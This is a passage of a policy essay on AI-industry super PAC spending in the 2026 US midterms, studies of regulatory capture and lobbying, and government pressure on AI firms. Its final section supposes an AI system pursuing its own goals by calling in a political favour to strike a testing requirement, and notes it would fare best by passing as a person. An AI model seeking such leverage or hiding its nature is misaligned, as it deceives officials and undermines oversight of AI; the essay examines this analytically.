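Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to expect an attack if they pushed for regulation without consulting the industry, while Public First wanted them to expect support. Four months before the vote, Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* predicted that a defeat for Bores would make other Democrats more afraid to regulate AI.

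The AI companies' spending seems unlikely to have left Lasher owing them a favour. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a pause on building data centres, and in his victory speech he told the companies that he would not be taking his cues "from either of you". A legislator could conclude from the race that writing an AI safety bill attracts attack ads, but also that voters will elect someone else who supports the same bill.

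The ads may not have cost Bores the seat. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million of support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin wanted the attacks to look foolish, and $19 million of support presumably helped Bores. Still, Leading the Future did not celebrate the result.

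The attack cost about a tenth of everything that AI super PACs spent on federal races. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end of the cycle, enough for two more attacks of that size. Like the sugar PACs, it depends on very few politicians refusing.

Its donors had also become less willing to give more. The Brockmans had been expected to donate another $25 million in 2026, but *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI's staff in June that he had no plans to do so. He wrote that the group had become a distraction for people at the company. Some employees had criticised his first donation, and others pooled more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. Politicians deciding whether to fear an AI company's money now have to consider whether opposition from its employees will stop executives from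 spending it.

### Safe seats and competitive ones

Both networks' candidates did well in the primaries. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won, one had lost, and two had not yet faced voters. Every candidate Public First Action supported had won except Bores. But most were incumbents, who usually win anyway.

The networks took some risks in the primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that most of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries went to competitive races, though Bores alone accounted for $21.3 million by that count. They were much more cautious in the general election. A few days before the vote, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

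Where one party always wins in November, the primary decides who goes to Congress, and it may be close. American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican who had been a lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC. The ad called him a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won the nomination.

General election ads for a candidate who is certain to win are harder to justify. She would win just as easily without them, so n in the repayment condition is close to zero. The money may buy some goodwill, and it does improve the donor's record of backing winners.

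Many reports on the November results combine AI money with money from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent about $170 million on the midterms. Molly White, a technology writer who tracks both, reported the morning after the election that the two industries' side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. The industries had spent $74.7 million on the nine losses, but $64 million of that was crypto money in a single Senate race in Ohio. The table separates the two industries' money, using figures from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. A dash means White lists no money from that industry.

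| Race | AI money | Crypto money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, Senate | – | $64 million for Jon Husted (R) or against Sherrod Brown (D) | Brown won |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Graham lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | $1.6 million against Gabe Evans (R) or for Manny Rutinel (D) | – | Rutinel won |
| Michigan, Senate | $1.0 million for Mike Rogers (R) | $0.8 million for Rogers | Rogers lost |
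| Alabama, 2nd District | $1.0 million for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | $0.2 million for Marques or against Shomari Figures (D) | Figures won |
| Maine, Senate | $0.8 million for Susan Collins (R) | – | Collins lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $0.5 million for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary, $0.6 million against her later | – | Buckhout lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $0.3 million for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | $13.9 million for Ricketts or against his opponent | Ricketts won |

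The AI money came from groups that disagree. Public First backed Marques and Ricketts and opposed Evans, while Leading the Future backed Graham and Buckhout. Public First called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but in the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either group lost.

Democrats won both houses of Congress, so a Republican needed more than a few million dollars of ads to win. In South Carolina, the ads may have hurt Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and portrayed her as more interested in data centres than in the cost of living. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that night.

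If voters dislike a supplier enough, n can fall below zero, and the politician is better off when the supplier leaves. An AI company could then gain more by threatening to endorse her than by threatening to oppose her.

It is less clear how much voters punished support for AI itself. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were "boosters". But Republicans are generally friendlier to data centres than Democrats, and members from competitive districts are the most likely to lose when their party does badly. Measuring the effect of support for AI would require comparing these 13 with Republicans in similar districts who were sceptical of AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

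### Fairshake and the fear of being next

Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, a network of crypto super PACs, and one of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, was also Fairshake's spokesman. Fairshake spent $131 million on 71 congressional races in 2024, according to Americans for Financial Reform. About $40 million of that helped Bernie Moreno defeat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio and a critic of the crypto industry. Fairshake took credit for Brown's defeat, and Brian Armstrong of the crypto exchange Coinbase said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

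*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that much of these PACs' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. Fairshake began 2026 with $193 million, enough for about three campaigns like the later one in Ohio, so it could not attack everyone who opposed it. But a legislator who saw what happened to Brown might give in before Fairshake had spent anything in her state. Such fear leaves little evidence, because members who vote for a crypto bill out of fear will seldom say so.

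Congress passed a major law on stablecoins (digital tokens that aim to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar) after the 2024 election, and CNBC presents it as a result of the spending. Fear of that spending probably helped win some votes, but President Trump and many Republicans also wanted the law. The Nation (2026) reported that Moreno later pressed for a second crypto bill and told an industry conference that the end of May 2026 was the effective deadline for passing it. He is a good example of a politician doing what his backers want, but he supported the industry before he won, so his conduct gives little evidence of leverage.

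Brown ran again in 2026, for Ohio's other Senate seat, and won despite the $64 million. Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent supported losing candidates.

White concludes that lawmakers have much less reason to be afraid now. I expect their fear to have fallen less than that suggests, because the two Ohio elections were never very good evidence of what the money did. In 2024 Trump won Ohio by about 11 points while Brown lost by less than 4, so Brown might well have lost without Fairshake. In 2026 the national mood helped him. Anyone who blamed crypto money for his 2024 loss was probably too frightened of it, but it may also be a mistake to treat the 2026 result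 as proof that the money is harmless.

Primaries give more reason for concern. Crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, of which $30.8 million supported winners. In Texas, where two sitting Democrats competed for one House seat, a Fairshake group spent nearly $5 million to help Christian Menefee defeat Al Green, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026). Few people vote in primaries, and those who do cannot use party labels to choose between candidates. A member in a safe seat may therefore take more notice of Green's defeat than of Brown's victory.

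Fairshake also shows how quickly these relationships can end. Crypto groups helped elect Shomari Figures to the House in 2024, then spent more than $200,000 against him in 2026. He won anyway, and now has little reason to thank or fear them. In Wisconsin, the industry spent $1.9 million trying and failing to keep Bryan Steil in office. He was the chairman of the House subcommittee on digital assets and one of the industry's most useful allies.

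### What the winners have done so far

It is too early to know whether AI money has bought any votes in Congress. Members first elected in November do not take office until January 2027. Incumbents have had a little more time, but CNBC reported in July 2026 that AI legislation was unlikely to pass that year, so they have had few chances to return or refuse a favour.

Before the election, the groups mostly chose politicians who already agreed with them. Public First's first spending went to Ricketts, who favoured export controls on chips, and to Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator who had blocked an attempt to override state AI laws in 2025. If they keep those positions, nobody will be able to tell whether the money made any difference. In May, Leading the Future endorsed three Democrats who had all said that AI needs regulation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If they became noticeably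 less keen on regulation, that could suggest the group's support had influenced them.

The member closest to the invented case may be Valerie Foushee, a Democratic House member from North Carolina. Axios reported in *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) that Public First spent $1.6 million to help her in her primary and that she led by just over 1,000 votes. She went on to win. The group could reasonably tell her that she needed its help, but so could other supporters. Because she was already a member, researchers can compare her votes in Congress before and after the primary.

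A fair test would examine votes on whether federal law should override state AI laws. Researchers could compare candidates who narrowly won primaries with Leading the Future's support against winners of similar primaries who had no such support, and check what each had said about the issue before the spending began. Only a handful of races would qualify, so the results would be imprecise even after several years. Crypto money would further complicate the comparison. American Mission and Fairshake's Republican arm both spent money in 15 races, always for the same candidate, according to Tech Influence Watch's *Top races influenced by crypto and AI industry super PAC money*. A winner who is friendly to technology companies in general may be grateful to both groups or to neither.

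The industry has had more visible success outside these elections. Transformer cites a report, based on one person close to the White House, that Andreessen Horowitz helped guide the administration on the contents of Trump's executive order against state AI laws. An affiliate of Leading the Future also held a reception for the chiefs of staff of Republican senators. Neither required getting a candidate elected first. By July, Congress had rejected several attempts to override state AI laws, which was what Leading the Future most wanted from it.

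AI companies and their executives also give directly to candidates, and they seem to be preparing for either party to win. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, received $108,887 from industry donors, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, received $104,300, according to Tech Influence Watch's *Elections*. Neither man was in danger of losing his seat, so the donors probably want the two leaders to listen to them.

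### Musk and Trump

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI and owns large stakes in SpaceX and Tesla, gave Donald Trump more help than any AI super PAC has given anyone. He spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to support Trump, and used his social network, X, to campaign for him. After the election, Trump put him in charge of DOGE, an effort to cut federal spending and staff. That role gave Musk access to agencies that regulate his companies or buy from them.

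Musk left the government at the end of May 2025. Within a week he publicly attacked Trump's main tax and spending bill. He wrote that Trump would have lost the election without him, and added, "Such ingratitude." Trump replied that the easiest way to save money would be to cancel Musk's government contracts and subsidies. Trump had just withdrawn his nomination of Jared Isaacman, a friend of Musk's, to run NASA. Congress passed the bill a month later, and it ended a tax credit that had helped Tesla sell cars.

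So the largest favour in recent American politics lost most of its force within seven months of the election. This is roughly what the repayment condition predicts. The Constitution bars Trump from being elected president again, so Musk could offer him little help with a future campaign of his own, although Trump still wanted Republicans to win the midterms. Musk had to rely mostly on Trump's gratitude, and he was insulting the president's most important bill at the time.

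The government's dependence on SpaceX lasted longer than any obligation Trump felt to Musk. When Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts, Musk said SpaceX would retire the Dragon spacecraft, which NASA uses to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, but he withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that the administration had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and decided that most were too important to the Pentagon and NASA to cancel. That month the Pentagon also gave Musk's AI company, xAI, a contract worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

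Musk and Trump gradually made peace. Musk dropped his plan for a new political party and attended a White House dinner in November 2025, and Trump nominated Isaacman again. By February 2026, SpaceX had bought xAI, so the same company made Musk's chatbot and the rockets the government needs. By then the Pentagon also wanted xAI's tools for its classified networks. Musk was spending on elections again in the midterms, though the candidate he backed in Texas lost, according to *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026).

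The value of the renewed friendship to Musk is hard to judge. Contracts for working rockets are not much of a favour, since the government might have signed them even if Trump still disliked him. A better test would be a decision that helped Musk but clearly hurt Trump. The 2025 quarrel gives little reason to expect such a decision, but it shows that a supplier can keep its government business after losing the president's goodwill.

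### When the government coerces the company

The government had no substitute for most of what SpaceX provided. Anthropic was in a weaker position in 2026 because the Pentagon could buy AI models from other companies.

In February the Pentagon wanted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to provide their tools without the usual restrictions. Transformer reported that OpenAI agreed to allow all lawful uses of ChatGPT. Anthropic resisted and wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security.

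Anthropic challenged the decision in court. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own designation by two votes to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

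The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. If a company hopes to gain leverage by making a government depend on it, an attentive government may exclude the company before the dependence becomes serious.

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the president's June executive order had called only for a "voluntary framework" and disclaimed any licensing requirement. According to a video caption in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), officials lifted the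 controls on the models, Mythos and Fable, after Anthropic added more safeguards. The government therefore seems to have changed the company's conduct in less than three weeks, which is much more than Leading the Future obtained from Congress in a year.

Anthropic may have suffered for funding opponents of the administration's plan to override state laws. A court found retaliation in one of the two Pentagon cases, though for the company's speech. But OpenAI, whose president had given generously to groups that the administration liked, also had to limit the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. OpenAI may have received a request, which is gentler than an order, because it was friendlier to the administration or because it agreed more quickly.

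McChesney's account of rent extraction fits only part of this, since officials wanted safeguards and unrestricted military use more than campaign money. But a company that can lose its best product at short notice has a strong reason to stay on good terms with whoever is in office. In the invented case, the new member could do the company a real service by striking the testing requirement, but she could do very little for it if the Commerce Department stopped sales of its newest model.

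## Studies of regulatory capture

The Commerce Department officials who made Anthropic withdraw its models had not run for office, so no AI company could have helped them win. Such officials write and enforce many of the detailed rules companies must follow. An industry that can influence them may not need any politician to owe it a favour.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in a 1971 article, "The Theory of Economic Regulation", that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. According to a summary in ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, a small group of producers can organise to get the rules it wants, while consumers are numerous, scattered and poorly informed. The producers pay for election campaigns, and they also use two methods that don't require an election: lobbying and offering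 politicians jobs after they leave office.

Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article became the founding text on regulatory capture, although he never used that phrase in it. An essay in ProMarket says he overclaimed when he wrote that regulation serves the industry "as a rule". In the classic version of the theory, established firms use regulation to fix prices or keep out competitors. Later researchers added the opposite case, in which an industry gets rules that are too weak. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the field defines capture narrowly as monopolies manipulating the agencies that regulate them, and broadly as special interests influencing any state action.

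Under the broad definition of capture, almost any successful lobbying could count. Carpenter and Moss's stricter test also requires harm to the public interest, intent and a plausible effect. As Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) note in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Carpenter also warned that a rule may match one group's wishes even if that group hasn't captured anyone. If an agency drops a testing requirement after a company objects, the company may have captured the agency, or the tests may not have worked.

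### How AI companies try to influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024 about which routes of influence AI companies were using. The experts were congressional staffers, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI models. The interviewer showed the experts a list of possible routes and asked which mattered most at the time. The table gives the results for ten of the routes.

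| Route | What the industry does | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steers which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbies, meets officials and speaks at hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influences researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withholds information or releases it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefits from officials' respect for its expertise or prestige | 7 |
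| Media capture | Influences journalists and what they publish | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Gives money to campaigns or presents to officials | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delays officials' work, for example with repeated lawsuits | 1 |
| Information overload | Sends officials more material than they can assess | 1 |
| Private threats | Threatens lawsuits, bad publicity or other harm | 0 |

A company that shapes the agenda may not have to ask politicians for anything. The company in the invented case would not need its amendment if the committee had never considered requiring tests. Interviewees said that companies tell policymakers the United States must avoid regulation to win a race with China, and that companies' own safety policies can become the starting point for new laws. Companies also like to shift arguments to technical details, which a former congressional staffer compared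 to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

Control of information helps companies capture regulators. One interviewee pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Officials who do not know how a company built or tested its model can hardly tell whether the company's objections to a rule are sound.

A shared outlook is harder to detect, because an official may sincerely come to see a problem as the industry does. She may respect the engineers who build the systems, or enjoy the company of "the cool tech CEO", as one interviewee put it. Nobody in the study suggested that regulators already identified with the AI industry, as some researchers think financial regulators did with banks.

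People also move between government and industry, a pattern known as the revolving door. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral, and lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company. Interviewees disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in 2024. Some expected it to matter more once AI rules were in force, when a company's survival might depend on how an agency interprets one line of law.

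Experts named donations as important in only four interviews. But the interviews took place before the AI super PACs existed, so donations and threats would probably both rank higher today. The numbers also measure how many experts thought a route was important, not how much effect it had.

Most interviewees did not believe that companies had captured US AI policy. They also named 14 goals that regulation should serve, from preventing harm to legal certainty. This makes Carpenter and Moss's test hard to apply, since a critic has to define the public interest before showing that policy moved away from it.

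### What a senator's departure costs a lobbyist

The revolving door between government and lobbying offers unusually good evidence of how long a connection lasts. A lobbyist who once worked for a senator knows how Congress works and has a friend there. When the senator leaves office, the lobbyist loses that connection but keeps the knowledge. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) used such departures to measure how much the connection was worth.

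One study used the lobbying reports that firms filed every six months between 1998 and 2008 to track former congressional staffers who had become lobbyists. It compared lobbyists whose former employer left Congress with those whose connections stayed the same, adjusting for changes that affected everyone with ties to the same party and chamber. Eighty-eight lobbyists lost a connection to a senator.

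The lobbyists' revenue fell by 24 percent on average after the senator left office. For a typical lobbyist in the study, this meant about $182,000 a year, though some of that revenue came from contracts shared with colleagues and was not personal income. Revenue had not been declining before the departure, and it dropped within six months. Three years later it was still 20 percent lower.

The size of the loss depended on the politician's power. It was 36 percent for lobbyists tied to senators on the Finance Committee, 31 percent for those tied to senators on Appropriations, and 35 percent for those tied to House members on Ways and Means, the tax-writing committee. Lobbyists whose former employers sat on none of the main tax and spending committees had no detectable loss. Expertise alone can't explain this pattern, because lobbyists still know tax law after a senator retires.

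Blanes i Vidal and colleagues call these connections a "perishable asset". The loyalty of Fong's committee members and the gains of Brazilian campaign suppliers faded similarly. A personal tie, whether friendship or a favour owed, seems to be worth little once the politician has left office.

The company that hires the lobbyist is better placed, because when one connection expires, it can hire a former aide to the next powerful senator. An industry with enough money can keep replacing connections this way without needing anyone in office to owe it a favour. Cooling-off periods, which make officials wait before they lobby, could make this harder, since a connection may expire during the wait.

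The study measures what clients were willing to pay for access, and offers no direct evidence that they got better laws. Some may have overpaid. The lobbyists also kept about three quarters of their revenue after the senator left. Some of that must have come from their expertise, but some came from other friends in Congress, and the study cannot separate the two.

### Evidence in comments on AI rules

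US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them before finalising it. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has warned of "information capture", in which well-funded participants gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical material. In November 2026 Tran and colleagues examined whether comments on AI policy fit this description. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies, and used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited.

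Businesses cited less evidence than most other commenters. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while comments of the same length from trade associations, government bodies, civil society groups and universities cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited laws and court cases about three times as often as businesses did, so firms may leave the formal arguments to their trade associations.

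Businesses were not unusual in citing their own work either. The 38 commenters who made 55 percent of all self-citations included universities and civil society groups as well as companies.

These results are evidence against the idea that AI companies overwhelm agencies with sources in public comments. They are weaker evidence about whether the companies influence agencies. A company may have test results that nobody else has, and can report them without citing anything. In a survey, former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. Tran and colleagues also left out supplementary attachments, where a company might put a long report. A company that can get a private meeting may not put much effort into a public comment.

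Nobody knows what effect the comments had, because many of the 40 proposals and requests have not led to regulation. An agency's published response would not be enough to tell either. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often discussed comments that they rejected, especially those from well-funded groups, and Love thinks that discussing them helps agencies defend their rules in court. Counting how often a final rule mentions a company would therefore overestimate the company's influence.

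### Attempts and changed decisions

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about AI regulation. The most common kinds involved shaping public debate (for instance, by claiming that regulation stifles innovation) and breaking or evading existing laws.

The researchers state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and their counts depend heavily on which articles they read. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles from a collection they had compiled themselves, but in only 3 percent of the 75 articles from the news agency Reuters. Some of the 249 instances would also fail Carpenter and Moss's test. For example, a company that ignores copyright law may be doing something wrong, but this does not in itself change any official's decision.

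Attempts at influence leave records, such as lobbying registers, comments and advertisements. According to figures cited by Wei and colleagues, industry hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. To show that lobbying changed a decision, a researcher also has to know what officials would have done without it, and officials rarely write that down.

Comparing successive drafts of a rule can give stronger evidence that companies changed a decision than counting lobbyists does. Birhane and colleagues cite a report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, written with industry participation, became weaker at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. But the drafters may also have been responding to national governments, or have decided that the early versions were unworkable. A better test would compare the provisions that companies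 opposed with similar ones that they ignored, and see which survived.

### Whether safety rules serve the largest companies

Some critics think AI companies warn about danger to get rules that hurt their smaller competitors. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that laws written for a new technology tend to protect established firms, because the best-organised companies shape them. He would rather have courts apply general law, such as the law on fraud and negligence. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge (2025), cited by Tran and colleagues, make nearly the opposite complaint, that technical claims about safety can steer governments away from binding oversight and towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms.

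Dickinson is right that the same rule can burden some firms far more than others. If the tests in the invented case cost every developer $5 million, that would be 0.05 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 25 percent for a start-up that takes in $20 million. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a threshold meant for today's most advanced models will eventually cover smaller firms' models too, and that some of those firms may be unable to comply.

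But a rule can be justified even if it is costly to small rivals. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. The cost of proving that a new medicine is safe and effective is much easier for large drug companies to bear than for small ones. The US banking rules of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, led many small banks to close. Peltzman accepts that such rules may do more good than harm. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) also warns against concluding that regulation is always worse than the problem it treats because politics distorts it. So the $5 million has to be weighed against the harm that the tests would prevent, including harm from start-ups' models.

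So far, the accusation also fits AI companies' behaviour rather poorly. Ball, who opposes a single central regulator, observes that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules that would shut out competitors. Most of the experts in Wei's study feared that capture would make rules too weak, and only three mentioned the use of AI policy to affect competition. One expert said that such barriers to competitors hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. In the 2026 midterms, money from AI companies and their executives went to both sides of the argument over regulation.

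In the hypothetical case, the company wants the testing requirement removed. If it thought the tests would protect it from start-ups, it could have asked the member to keep them. A determined critic could allege capture either way. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies that accuse others of capture when the accusation serves their own interests.

### How much depends on elections

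Nearly all the routes in the table could work on an official who never faces voters, though campaign donations could not. Elections still affect the other routes indirectly, because they decide whom a company needs to influence. A new president appoints new agency heads, and a new majority in Congress chooses new committee chairs. Lobbyists can also benefit from an election without helping to win it. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists with ties to the Democrats earned more when Democrats controlled Congress.

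A company can prepare for either election result by hiring people from both parties. It would lose some contacts after each election and keep the rest, without spending anything on the candidates. Helping a candidate win may still get the company a meeting sooner, as it did for the donors in Kalla and Broockman's experiment. On this evidence, electoral help adds to an industry's influence but is not its main source.

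Companies can also pressure a government by threatening to leave. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) give the example of Singapore, where the technology industry produced 17.7 percent of national income in 2024. They argue that such dependence could let AI firms deter strict rules, whoever is in office. Their argument is mostly conceptual, and they also list ways for a state to resist, such as restricting a company's access to electricity or chips.

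### Why reliance on expertise can outlast gratitude

Gratitude may end with one repayment, but officials need technical advice whenever a new question comes up. Their successors need it too. If the member in the invented case loses her seat, the winner may know as little about testing AI models as she did, and he may well call the same company even though it helped his opponent. He runs little risk of scandal, since legislators are supposed to consult people who know the subject.

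Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies also help pay for technical staff in Congress. The former staffer who made the comparison with the military said that their expertise sometimes makes offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This may be because the staff catch bad ideas or because they share the industry's outlook. The same interviewee recalled a hearing at which former cybercrime officials, by then working for a cryptocurrency exchange, mixed useful information with points that suited their employer. A legislator without her own experts would struggle to tell the two apart.

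This influence weakens when officials have other sources of advice. Wei and colleagues recommend more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that develops technical standards, as well as public computing resources and non-industry research funding. Competing companies can also correct one another if they disagree. One interviewee considered industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments often defer to it.

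Expertise also influences the member only while she believes what the company tells her, whereas a favour owed can influence her even if she doesn't. If the company persuades her that the tests are useless, she will strike the requirement willingly. But if an independent researcher then shows her that they work, the company cannot ask her to strike it anyway in return for a past favour.

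## AI systems as creditors and the scenarios in which AI gains power

Every creditor so far has been a person or an organisation, but in the invented case software did much of the work that won the election. Suppose that a year later the AI system itself, for reasons of its own, asks the politician it helped elect to strike the testing requirement. Whether she feels obliged depends partly on whether people repay machines at all.

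### Whether people repay help from a machine

An early experiment suggests that people do return favours to computers. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, had 76 people use a computer that appeared to search the web for information they needed. Half got very useful results and half got mediocre results. The participants could then help a computer by comparing colours on its screen, supposedly so that it could learn how people see them, and they could stop whenever they liked. Some did this on the computer they had just used, and others on an identical computer beside it that they had not used.

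People who had received very useful results from a computer completed 11.0 comparisons on average for the same computer and 5.9 for a different one. They also spent longer on the task for the same computer (104 seconds against 60) and made fewer mistakes. People who had received mediocre results made more mistakes for the same computer than for a different one, which Fogg and Nass interpret as retaliation. The participants seem to have felt they owed something to a particular machine, but a modern AI system runs in a data centre, so its users have no such machine to feel indebted to.

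Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012), in *I’d Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, repeated parts of the experiment and did not find the effect. Their computer gave students either relevant or useless advice about surviving in a desert, then asked them to rank colours by brightness. The 54 students in the analysis did about 11 rankings on average, with no significant difference between those given relevant advice and those given useless advice. But the number of rankings varied so widely between students that the study, with groups of 24 and 30, could easily have missed the difference of five rankings that Fogg and Nass found.

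Newer experiments use real money. von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) recruited 1,198 Americans for *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*. In one game, the first player could give up an outcome that favoured him and let the second player choose how to divide some money. The researchers estimated how much weight the second player put on the first player's earnings. A weight of zero means she cares only about her own money, and a weight of a half means she values both players' money equally.

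Kind treatment by a human raised this weight by 0.13. Kind treatment by a machine had a similar effect if a person would receive the machine's earnings. The effect disappeared if nobody would receive the earnings or if the players did not know who would.

It is sensible for a player to refuse to give up money for a machine that cannot spend it, so the result is weaker evidence about an AI system that could actually use a favour. But people also seem to choose convenient beliefs about machines. Among players who did not know where the machine's earnings would go, 42 percent said that nobody would get them, compared with 18 percent of a separate group who read the same instructions but had no money at stake. A politician who would rather not return an AI system's favour could similarly tell herself that software has no use for favours.

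People's willingness to repay an AI's trust also varies by country. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, used a trust game in which the second player could split 140 points equally or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Among Americans whose partner had trusted them, 75 percent shared with a human but only 34 percent with an AI agent. In Japan the figures were 66 and 56 percent, a gap that could be due to chance. Across this and a second game, Japanese players who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. The agents were simple programs that cooperated as often as human players had. Each participant met an agent only once, and a politician might feel differently about a system she had worked with every day for a year.

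*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) tested a real language model with 3,552 people. In the main experiment, ChatGPT sometimes made decisions for a participant who kept the resulting money. In a trust game, partners returned slightly less when ChatGPT had decided to trust them than when a person had (2.35 against 2.55 on the study's measure). Overall reciprocity hardly differed, at 0.62 and 0.63. When people did not know whether ChatGPT or a human had decided, they behaved much as they did towards humans. An AI system trying to collect favours would therefore probably do best by letting politicians think they were dealing with a person.

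If people do feel indebted after a machine helps them, the company using it may benefit. *When thanks have nowhere to go* (Wu, Son and Ko, 2026) surveyed 462 guests in China who had used hotel service robots. Guests who found the robots sociable and enjoyable reported feeling more indebted, and those who felt more indebted reported more loyalty to the hotel's brand. The survey can't show causation, since people who like a hotel may answer every question favourably. But the results fit the experiments, in which people were most willing to repay a machine when a human stood to gain.

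None of these experiments involved a politician or a favour that mattered much. For now, they suggest that the pull of gratitude (g in the repayment condition) is close to zero toward a machine with no human behind it, at least in the United States, but may be nearly normal toward the people behind a machine.

### What an AI creditor would need

A creditor doesn't need the politician's gratitude if it has something to withhold. But it must still exist when the time comes to collect, know what it did, get the credit for it, and have a use for the favour it is owed. The table compares a typical AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, with the company that runs it.

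| What a creditor needs | A current AI agent | The company |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting identity | Runs on a model that its developer may replace within months | Can last for decades |
| Memory of the help | Has the records that its operator lets it keep | Has contracts, emails and staff who remember |
| Recognition as the source of the help | Usually loses the credit to the company | Has its name on the invoice |
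| Freedom to withhold help | Can refuse a task until someone replaces it | Can end the contract |
| A use for the favour | Has one only if it has goals beyond its task | Wants contracts and lighter rules |

A House member serves for two years. If an AI model helps her, the company will probably have replaced it several times before she runs again. The next model may have the same brand name but none of the same goals. In Fong's study of committee seats, members' extra loyalty disappeared once the leader who had appointed them left. A debt to a retired model could likewise disappear, or it could pass to the company.

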